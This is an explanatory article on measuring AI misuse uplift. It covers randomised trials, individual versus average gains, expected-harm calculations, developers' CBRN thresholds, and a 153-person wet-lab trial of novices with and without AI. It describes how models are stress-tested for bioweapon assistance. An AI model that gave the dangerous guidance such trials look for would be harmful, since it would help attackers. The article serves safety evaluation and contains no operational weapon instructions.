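# Average gains and rare large gains in trials of AI misuse

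## What does an AI misuse trial measure?

An AI misuse trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with a task connected to serious harm, such as the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The models tested are mostly large language models, which write answers to users' questions and run products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, notes that the best models outscore human experts on several tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. AI companies and governments therefore worry that untrained people could use these models to learn dangerous skills. A model's test scores don't show how much it would help a novice, who may ask the wrong questions, fail to notice a wrong answer, or follow the instructions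 and still ruin the experiment through poor technique. To measure that, researchers have to recruit people and have them attempt the task with the model.

AI misuse trials aim to measure uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model compared with having only the internet. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, uses the word in nearly the same sense. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call it a misnomer, since some studies find that access to AI does not improve people's performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement, while the true effect may be zero or negative.

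The fear behind AI misuse trials is often that a model might help most users only a little but help a few motivated ones a great deal, and that those few would be the dangerous ones. Yet researchers usually choose a trial's size and analysis to detect a difference between two groups' averages. Whether such a trial can reveal a few people who gain enormously depends on exactly what it measures.

### The usual design

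Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, seven of which examined, at least in part, worst-case misuse by an attacker. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials with at least one group that had a language model and one that did not. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. The researchers found the interviewees through a chain of referrals, so these figures are only a rough guide to the field.

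Each group in a trial is called an arm. People in the AI arm get one or more models as well as the internet, and people in the internet-only arm get the internet with AI tools blocked. This comparison matters because a novice can already learn a lot from search engines, video sites and open textbooks, and the trial measures only what the model adds to them.

Trials assign volunteers to arms at random. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician assigned equal proportions of volunteers to the two arms, using a program that anyone can audit afterwards. The volunteers then attempt a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, because asking them to do the dangerous one would be unethical. The substitute may be a routine laboratory procedure that requires similar skills, a written plan, or a set of problems on a computer. Sometimes the researchers record end-to-end success,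 meaning completion of every required step of a task, scored yes or no. Often they use a proxy outcome instead, a measured result such as a graded plan or a quiz score that stands in for real-world success.

The people who score the work should not know which arm it came from, since an assessor who expects AI to help may mark the AI arm's work generously. Hong and colleagues had volunteers hand in samples under code numbers. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the two arms' samples together before anyone assessed them. The researchers could not blind the volunteers, who knew whether they had a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines* lists two ways this can distort a result. People who know they were not given the AI model may lose heart and try less, which exaggerates its effect, or they may work harder to prove a point, which understates it.

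Before a trial starts, careful teams also register it publicly and name its main outcome, so that they cannot later pick whichever outcome came out best. Hong and colleagues did this, and they filed their detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which arm.

The weak point specific to AI trials is the internet-only arm, because its participants may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations of AI models, notes that search engines now have built-in AI and that participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after the day's session. Bonuses for good performance give them a reason to do so. Such AI use makes the two arms more alike and pulls the measured uplift towards zero. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the volunteers' devices and on the network, and forbade study outside the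 sessions.

### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe what a trial estimates by imagining two outcomes for every participant. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome that person $i$ would have with the AI model and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcome that the same person would have without it. These are the person's potential outcomes. The difference between them is the individual gain:

$$\text{individual gain} = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

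A volunteer who would score 62 with the model and 55 without it has an individual gain of 7 points. If the model's advice would instead mislead her and lower her score to 50, her gain is −5. Nobody can observe her gain directly, because she is either in the AI arm or not, and only one of the two outcomes happens. This is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Imai, 2026, *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*).

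Trials get round the problem by aiming at a group. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome if everyone had the AI model minus the mean outcome if no one had it. With $E$ standing for the average over a population,

$$\text{average treatment effect} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

The second equality holds because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences. Hernán and Robins (2024) stress this in their textbook *Causal Inference*, and much of the difficulty with rare large gains comes from this fact. The average treatment effect is the sum of the individual gains divided by the number of people, so any set of gains with the same sum gives the same average for the same number of people.

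To estimate the average gain, researchers need two groups that would have performed alike under the same conditions. If volunteers chose their own arm, people at ease with computers might pick the AI model, and they might have scored higher anyway. Hernán and Robins illustrate how such a comparison can mislead with an invented family of 20 Greek gods. A heart transplant makes no difference to them on average, since ten would die if all of them had the operation and ten would die if none did. But seven of the 13 who receive a transplant die (54%), compared with three of the seven who don't (43%). This makes the operation look harmful, when the explanation may be that the sicker gods got the new hearts.

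Random assignment breaks the link. Skill, patience, prior knowledge and traits that nobody recorded then differ between the arms only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the trial grows. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable, meaning that the expected results would have been the same if the groups had swapped arms. The mean score in the AI arm therefore estimates what the mean would be if everyone had the model, and the mean score in the internet-only arm estimates what it would be if no one did. The difference between the two scores estimates the average treatment effect.

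Randomised trials work well for estimating average gains because researchers need only one outcome from each person, either with or without AI access, and no theory about who gains or how gains vary. This works only if the arms stay separate and the volunteers don't influence one another's results. The average applies to the kind of people who enrolled, using the models they had.

### Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

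For a yes-or-no outcome such as end-to-end success, the mean is simply the share of people who succeed. Epidemiologists call that share the risk, even when the outcome is something the participant wants. There are three common ways to compare the risks in two arms. Let $p_1$ be the share who succeed in the AI arm and $p_0$ the share who succeed in the internet-only arm:

$$\text{risk difference} = p_1 - p_0$$

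$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

An imaginary trial has 50 people in each arm, close to the median size that Paskov and colleagues found. Ten people succeed in the AI arm and five in the internet-only arm, so $p_1$ is 0.20 and $p_0$ is 0.10. The risk difference is 0.10, or 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 2. The odds of success are 10 to 40 in the AI arm and 5 to 45 in the internet-only arm, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

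The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. If 40 of 50 people succeeded with AI and 30 of 50 without it, the risk ratio would be 1.33 and the odds ratio 2.67. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio could overestimate how much the model helped by a factor of two or more.

Ratios and differences also serve different purposes. Hernán and Robins give the example of an outcome that befalls 3 people in a million with a treatment and 1 in a million without it, so the risk ratio is 3 and the risk difference is 0.000002. Estimating how many extra successes to expect in a large population requires the difference, while the ratio gives the factor by which the chance has risen. The risk difference is an average of individual gains, whereas the risk ratio describes the population as a whole and does not equal the average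 of individual ratios.

### Allowing for chance

The success rate doubled in the imaginary trial, but there were only 15 successes in total. Assigning the same 100 volunteers to groups differently might have produced eight successes against seven. Researchers use a few standard tools to account for this chance variation. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways people misread these tools.

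A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The method behind a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true effect in 95% of valid uses, but this doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of being right. For the imaginary trial, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for the risk ratio of about 0.74 to 5.43, so the data are compatible with a model that somewhat lowers the success rate and with one that multiplies it by five. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people draw fewer false conclusions from intervals than from significance tests, but that many still overstate how certain an interval is.

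A P value is the probability of a result at least as far from "no effect" as the one observed, if the AI model had no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. In the example it is about 0.16. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the P value is 0.05 or less, so this one is not significant. Greenland and colleagues stress that a nonsignificant result is not evidence that the effect is zero or even small, because a small trial can easily fail to detect a large effect. Some misuse trials, including that of Hong and colleagues, use a one-sided test, which counts only results in the direction of AI helping. A one-sided test would roughly halve the P value here, to 0.08.

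Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the AI model raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people in each arm would reach significance on a two-sided test only about 29% of the time. Researchers commonly aim for 80% or 90% power, and they would need about 200 people in each arm to reach 80% for this effect. Power is specific to one effect, so a trial with high power to detect a shift in the average may have very little power to detect other effects.

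### Equal averages, unequal gains

Suppose that 100 people take part in a trial with a scored outcome, and that we could know each person's gain. The gains could follow any of these patterns.

| Individual gains among 100 people | Average treatment effect | Largest individual gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 gain 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 people gain 50 points, 98 gain nothing | 1 point | 50 points |
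| 2 people gain 49 points, 98 lose 1 point | 0 points | 49 points |

The average treatment effect is 1 point if everyone gains 1 point, and also if one person in 50 gains 50 points and the rest gain nothing. The model is a minor convenience in the first case, but in the second it transforms what that person can do. Gains that differ from person to person are called heterogeneous effects. A high-gain individual is someone whose gain is far above the average, and the tail of the distribution is the few largest gains.

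Real researchers have no such observer. They see one score from each person, and they may never see how the high-gain people score with the model. If two of the 100 volunteers would gain 50 points from the model and half of the 100 are randomly assigned to each arm, both will land in the internet-only arm in about one trial in four.

When some people gain from AI, the average effect can be zero only if others lose. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, and a person who acts on bad advice can end up worse off than one who looked the matter up. Hernán and Robins give an example with a yes-or-no outcome, in which a transplant saves six of a family of 20 gods and kills six others, so its average effect is zero. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that in AI trials, too, the average effect may be near zero while some subgroups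 gain or lose a great deal. In the bottom row of the table, two people gain 49 points each, but a researcher who compared only the averages would find no uplift. Recruiting more volunteers would not change this, because the true average is zero.

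## Does the danger depend on the average gain or on the largest gains?

Two AI models can produce the same average gain, one by helping everybody a little and the other by helping a few people enormously. Which is more dangerous depends on how gains turn into harm. Risk analysts usually measure the danger as expected harm, the average damage they would expect given how many people try to cause it and how often they succeed.

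### Expected harm as a sum over people

To compare AI companies' safety rules, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm for each route that an attacker might take. They multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm that a success causes. The same calculation works person by person. Let $t_i$ be the probability that person $i$ tries to carry out an attack, $s_i$ the probability that the attempt succeeds, and $d_i$ the damage if it does. Then

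$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i t_i \, s_i \, d_i$$

An AI model could change all three factors. It might encourage people to attempt attacks they would otherwise have thought hopeless, and it might make a successful attack more destructive. A misuse trial measures only the chance of success. The researchers ask every volunteer to attempt the same task, so even a perfect trial could not show whether AI changes the number of attempts.

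For simplicity, suppose that AI changes only the chance of success and that every successful attack does the same damage, $d$. Write $g_i$ for the individual gain, which here is the rise in person $i$'s chance of success due to the model. The extra harm is then

$$\text{extra expected harm} = d \sum_i t_i \, g_i$$

A gain therefore counts in proportion to the person's chance of attempting an attack. If one person has a 1 in 10 chance and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the same gain counts 10,000 times as much for the first person.

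Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers are all certain to try and have no chance of success without AI. If a model raises each attacker's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.001, which is one. If it instead raises the chance of 10 attackers from 0 to 10% and doesn't help the others, the expected number is 10 × 0.10, which is also one.

| Effect of the model on 1,000 would-be attackers | Average gain | Expected extra successes | Chance of at least one success |
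|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 go from 0 to 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1 | 63% |
| 10 go from 0 to 10%, 990 gain nothing | 0.1 points | 1 | 65% |
| 1 goes from 0 to 100%, 999 gain nothing | 0.1 points | 1 | 100% |

The last column assumes that each attacker succeeds or fails independently of the others. It matters if a single success would be a catastrophe and a second would hardly make things worse. Even then, ten people who each have a 10% chance of success are barely more dangerous than a thousand who each have a 0.1% chance. The difference becomes large only when the model makes one person nearly certain to succeed.

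If researchers could record real success, yes or no, among the people who would really attempt misuse, the average treatment effect would be the right quantity to estimate. A rare large gain would deserve no more weight than it already has in the average. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) contrasts worst-case uplift for determined bad actors with average improvements for typical users. That contrast makes sense when the typical users and the bad actors are different people, but an average taken over only the bad actors already includes the worst cases.

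### Where a trial's average goes wrong

Would-be attackers don't volunteer for trials, and they may gain more or less from a model than the people who do. Suppose an attack has two steps, planning and laboratory work, and the model raises everyone's chance of getting the plan right from 20% to 80% but doesn't help with the laboratory work. A novice with a 1% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly goes from a 0.2% chance of completing both steps to 0.8%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. A technician with a 50% chance goes from 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 points. If the people who would try are mostly technicians, a trial of novices would badly understate the danger. But a technician might already know how to plan the work, in which case the model would add little. We therefore can't tell from the volunteers' average gain alone whether a trial understates or overstates the danger.

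The model multiplies the novice's and the technician's chances by four, so a ratio hides the difference between them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, as the main measure of uplift. If someone could do nothing without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model needs the highest level of scrutiny. A person whose chance of success rises from 0 to 0.1% and one whose chance rises from 0 to 10% both have an infinite ratio, though the second is 100 times as likely to succeed. An infinite ratio shows that a new ability exists, but not how much harm to expect.

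A proxy outcome can also mislead. Suppose that experts grade attack plans out of 100, that everyone scores 50 without AI, and that only a plan scoring 90 or more has a realistic chance of working. One model raises every score to 55. Another raises 5% of people to 95 and leaves the rest at 50, so the average rises by only 2.25 points. Researchers who compared averages would judge the first model more than twice as dangerous, but only the second gives anyone a plan with a realistic chance of working. Real grades don't have such a sharp cut-off, but the same problem arises whenever the chance of success rises steeply near the top of the scale. The average score then doesn't measure the average chance of success, which is the quantity in the formula.

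Persistence matters because a trial usually ends long before a determined person would give up. Suppose a model raises the chance of success in one attempt from 1% to 5%. A trial that allowed each volunteer one attempt would find a gain of 4 percentage points. Over 20 independent attempts, the model would raise the chance of succeeding at least once from 18% to 64%, a gain of 46 points. Real attempts may not be independent, since a person who fails because he lacks a skill will probably fail again for the same reason. Each attempt also costs money and risks discovery. But someone who learns from his failures would do better than the calculation implies, and a model that helps him find his mistakes could speed up that learning.

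Finally, an average gain that looks negligible can matter when many people use the model. If 100 million people used it and 1 in 100,000 of them would attempt an attack, there would again be 1,000 would-be attackers. Raising each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points would produce one extra success on average, or one per 100 million users. No trial could detect that. Even a trial that recruited 1,000 real would-be attackers, with 500 in each arm, would produce on average only half an extra success in the AI arm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should plan such trials on the principle that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

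### Does AI join motive to ability?

These problems matter most if the people who want to cause mass harm are also the people who would gain most from AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that they are. Mass destruction takes both motive and ability, an idea he draws from an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy published about 25 years earlier. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career, so they have a lot to lose and rarely want to kill large numbers of people. The people who do want to are mostly unable to. Amodei thinks this negative correlation has protected the world, and he fears that AI will break it by giving an unskilled but malicious person the abilities of a trained virologist.

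He is more concerned about guidance over time than about facts a model might reveal. He compares this guidance to technical support, in which an expert helps an ordinary person fix one problem after another, but it would last weeks or months. In the formula's terms, he expects the largest gains among people with a high chance of trying. He also thinks experts could do more damage with AI than without it, which would raise $d$.

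The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act to destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. He argued that a world population of billions is always likely to include a few such people, so a technology that made mass destruction easy enough would very probably lead to it unless states became far better at preventing individuals from acting. The argument holds even if malicious people are rare, as long as a very large number of people have access to the technology and it removes the need for unusual skill.

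Amodei's critics accept much of his starting point. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it, and answers that most people don't want to do it. The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. It also notes that biological attacks are extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them.

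Very few of the many biologists have carried out attacks, which is good evidence that ability alone doesn't produce attackers but weaker evidence about what would happen if ability became common. At the current rate, 25 years of graduates would make a pool of about 250,000 American biologists. Suppose one of them has carried out a biological attack since 2001. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people who were as likely as the biologists to want to use it, the same rate would give 400 attackers over a similar period. One case can't establish a rate, and a standard 95% interval for the 400 runs from about 10 to more than 2,000. The calculation also assumes that a model could make an ordinary person as capable as a professional biologist, which the critics dispute. Still, it shows why the rarity of attacks by biologists can't settle the argument, since that rarity is weak evidence about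 people who have never had the ability.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what stops people who do have a motive, and many of those barriers are practical. Anterola and colleagues describe a biological attack as a chain of stages. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so a large improvement in planning does little if another stage remains almost impossible. They find that measured gains from AI are large for information but small and uncertain for the whole process. However, they caution that a barrier protects less when an attacker has several ways past it. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance together. They also argue that laboratory automation and specialised biology software are weakening the practical barriers.

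Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent loners are often erratic, and a process that takes months may demand more persistence than most of them have. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, and it is hard to aim at particular victims. He considers this weak protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have shown great patience, and even a very rare motive only has to lead to one attack. He doesn't expect attacks as soon as they become possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up across millions of people and several years.

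If the patience objection is right and most would-be attackers would give up after two weeks, paid volunteers who keep coming to the laboratory might gain more from AI than the attackers would, and a trial would overstate the danger. This would not apply to the few patient attackers, who would account for most of the expected harm.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Two past cases show how motive, skill and persistence have combined in practice. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. It also had a biological programme led by Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.) Endo tried to produce two biological agents but, by Amodei's account, still lacked the expertise and resources to succeed in 1995.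 The sarin attack killed far fewer people than it might have, which Manheim attributes to the group's failure to work out how and where to release it.

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and, according to Transformer, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Amodei writes that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind them. Ivins died in 2008, and the case never went to trial. If he was responsible, the attacker had professional skill and worked in the field, a combination that Amodei says is rare.

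Both sides can cite Aum, which failed with biological weapons despite having a motive, an organisation and a trained specialist. Its failure suggests that scientific training was not enough and that practical barriers can stop a group far better equipped than a lone attacker with a chatbot. It also suggests that a persistent group with some skill could gain a great deal from a model that helps find mistakes. A model might have helped Aum more with organising the release than with the science. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that this operational side of an attack is less well understood, and most tests of AI models concentrate on laboratory work.

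The known perpetrators are also a biased sample. Amodei notes that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict his claim that motive and ability rarely go together. He explains that if an attack demands great skill, only skilled people succeed, however many unskilled people would have liked to do the same. The history is therefore little evidence of how unskilled attackers would fare with AI, and it can't provide a baseline either. Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, so any estimate of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage rests on expert judgement that nobody can check against outcomes.

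The cases suggest that a novice working alone for a few days in a trial is a poor stand-in for at least some of the people who pose the danger. None of the attackers resembled a typical chatbot user. Aum was a group, whoever sent the letters probably had years of experience, and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs through the post as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

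### Whose gain do developers' thresholds concern?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how capable a model must become before the company has to add safeguards. Anterola and colleagues quote the wording that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used for biological and chemical weapons as of July 2026. OpenAI's wording is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the criteria that Amazon's researchers used to put such thresholds into practice. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

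| Developer and level | Who must gain | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower level (CB-1) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" them to obtain and use a weapon |
| Anthropic, upper level (CB-2) | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | "Significantly help" with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes |
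| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the technical work without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Provide enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
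| Amazon researchers' criteria | People with some, but minimal, technical training | Lead to success "across users with a given frequency" |

Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the formula at the start of this section. Because it refers to expected harm, it covers both a small gain for many actors and a large gain for a few, if the total harm is severe. The company doesn't state how many actors it assumes, and nobody can calculate expected harm from a trial result without that number.

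Anthropic's lower threshold also doesn't specify how many people a model must help. A model that greatly helped one person in 100 and did nothing for the rest would significantly help some individuals with basic technical backgrounds, but it might not help the typical one. The company's policy says that a developer should argue convincingly that there is no significant increase in the likelihood of individual users or small teams causing catastrophic harm. If "likelihood" means the chance that anyone causes a catastrophe, the policy covers rare high-gain individuals. If it means the chance for a given user, a tiny increase could be overlooked even with millions of users. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold, and that it would probably revise the text.

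OpenAI's High threshold refers to novices in the plural but gives no share or number, so on a literal reading a model that enabled even a few of them would meet it. The risk that OpenAI lists beside the threshold is an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, which is close to the expected number of successes. The baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so an internet-only arm with AI blocked is a reasonable approximation of it. The Critical threshold requires only that the model can enable "an expert", which read literally means that one is enough, and a trial that measured the average expert could miss that person. A model can also meet the Critical threshold by doing the technical work without human intervention, which doesn't involve any user's gain.

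The thresholds for damage also differ, which affects whose gains count. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Amazon's researchers used scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and California's SB 53, an AI safety law, applies to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If AI enabled someone to carry out a smaller attack, that person's gain might count under the California law but not under OpenAI's definition.

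OpenAI may change its wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. It was still using the High level on 30 October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI kept the model at High because it passed indicative thresholds in three of four evaluations. It scored 85% on one of them, a test of knowledge about biological risk with a threshold of 80%, after OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The High level concerns what novices can do with the model, and a score that measures the model's knowledge can't show whether a typical novice or only an exceptional one would gain.

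Amazon's researchers come closest to stating how many users must succeed, because their reliability criterion refers to how often users succeed. But they judged uplift in attack plans by comparing the average scores of groups with and without the model. If the model produced a few excellent plans among many poor ones, those averages could barely change.

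## What did the largest laboratory trial find, and what could it not rule out?

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025. Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, explained why in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they could not do otherwise.

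### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The AI arm had 77 people and the internet-only arm had 76. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which arm they were in. Participants worked in the laboratory for four hours a day over 39 sessions.

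The volunteers attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. The researchers told the volunteers what to achieve, but the volunteers had to find their own methods, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that also listed things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

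People in the AI arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. None of the models had safety classifiers, the filters AI companies use to catch dangerous requests, so these can't explain a poor result. The assessors did not know which arm a sample came from.

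The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. This was the trial's closest measure of end-to-end success, but it was not quite equivalent because the researchers supplied the materials for producing the virus, so no participant had to rely on DNA they had assembled themselves.

### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed all three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 in the internet-only arm. If the models had no effect, the AI arm would do at least this well about 76% of the time. The other results were slightly more favourable to AI.

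| Task | AI arm | Internet-only arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

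The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in cell culture, the growing of human cells, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

Twenty-five volunteers dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. Among the 128 who kept coming, 80% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet-only arm, a significant difference. Comparing only those who stayed can mislead, because AI might affect who gives up, but the arms lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12), so this is probably a small problem. However, the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks, so the cell culture result is weaker evidence than it would be if that were the only task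 tested.

Many people completed only part of a task, so the researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. (The summary by Active Site counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead at 16.) The steps within a task are not independent, because someone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four. A few extra people who made a good start can therefore put one arm ahead at every later step. A statistical model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress further. AI probably helped novices start and advance, but the trial provides little evidence that it helped them finish.

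Only nine participants finished across both arms, so the main result depends on very few people. Active Site acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". If AI made no difference to anyone, the same nine people would have finished in either arm. In that case, swapping two of the five internet-only finishers with two people who failed in the AI arm would have given six finishers with AI against three without, a risk ratio of 1.97. Moving two finishers the other way would have given two against seven, a ratio of 0.28. Journalists would have reported the first result as AI doubling novices' success and the second as AI badly hindering them. Random assignment would put at least six of the nine in the AI arm about one time in four.

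No one knows whether any of the four people who finished with AI needed it. At the internet-only arm's success rate, about five of the 77 people in the AI arm would have finished without it, so all four might have finished anyway. But one of them could equally have failed with the internet alone, in which case AI gave that person the largest gain possible. AI might then also have caused others to fail, perhaps by giving them bad advice.

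### What the limit of 2.62 applies to

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that uses evidence from each task to inform the estimates for the others. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

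The researchers conclude that average uplift was probably modest, and that an effect above about 2.6 can likely be excluded. This effect is the average success rate of people with AI divided by that of people without it, on a task typical of the five. The limit does not apply to each task separately, and the interval for measuring RNA reaches 4.43. Because the ratio compares averages, it does not show how the gains are spread among people or rule out larger gains for some of them.

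For example, suppose AI takes one novice in 50 from no chance of completing the core tasks to certain success and makes no difference to the other 49. The overall success rate would rise from 6.6% to 8.6%, a risk ratio of 1.3, which is almost exactly the model's estimate for the core tasks and far below its upper limit. The ratio would be the same if AI multiplied every novice's chance of success by 1.3.

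The statistical model could not have distinguished these two cases. It allows volunteers to differ in skill and tasks to differ in how much AI helps, but the researchers do not describe a term that lets the gain from AI differ between people. Such a term would have helped little, because each volunteer worked in only one arm of the trial.

### What the experts expected

The trial's planners expected far more people to complete the core tasks than did. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish, or about 14 people against 31. Their estimate for cell culture was close, with 53% of the internet-only arm expected to succeed and 55.3% succeeding. Their estimates were far too high for assembling DNA (58.5% expected, 18% achieved) and producing the virus (42% expected, 12% achieved). The trial was therefore much too small for its main comparison.

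Independent forecasters made a similar mistake. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

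The trial did not clearly rule out the gains that experts had forecast, though they were surprised that AI helped so little. The planners expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.15, and the median forecasts imply a factor of 2.25. Both figures lie within the main result's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 and within the pooled intervals. The virologists, whose forecasts of the success rates were furthest off, expected a factor of only about 1.33, close to the 1.32 that the researchers later estimated with their model for the core tasks.

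The trial does contradict the experts on the risk difference. The 95% interval for the difference, −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, excludes both the planners' 21.6 points and the forecasters' 15. The difference matters more than the ratio for expected harm, which depends on how many extra people succeed. But it was bound to be small when the tasks were so hard and the time so short. With six months, more volunteers might have finished in both arms, and the same ratio would have produced a larger difference.

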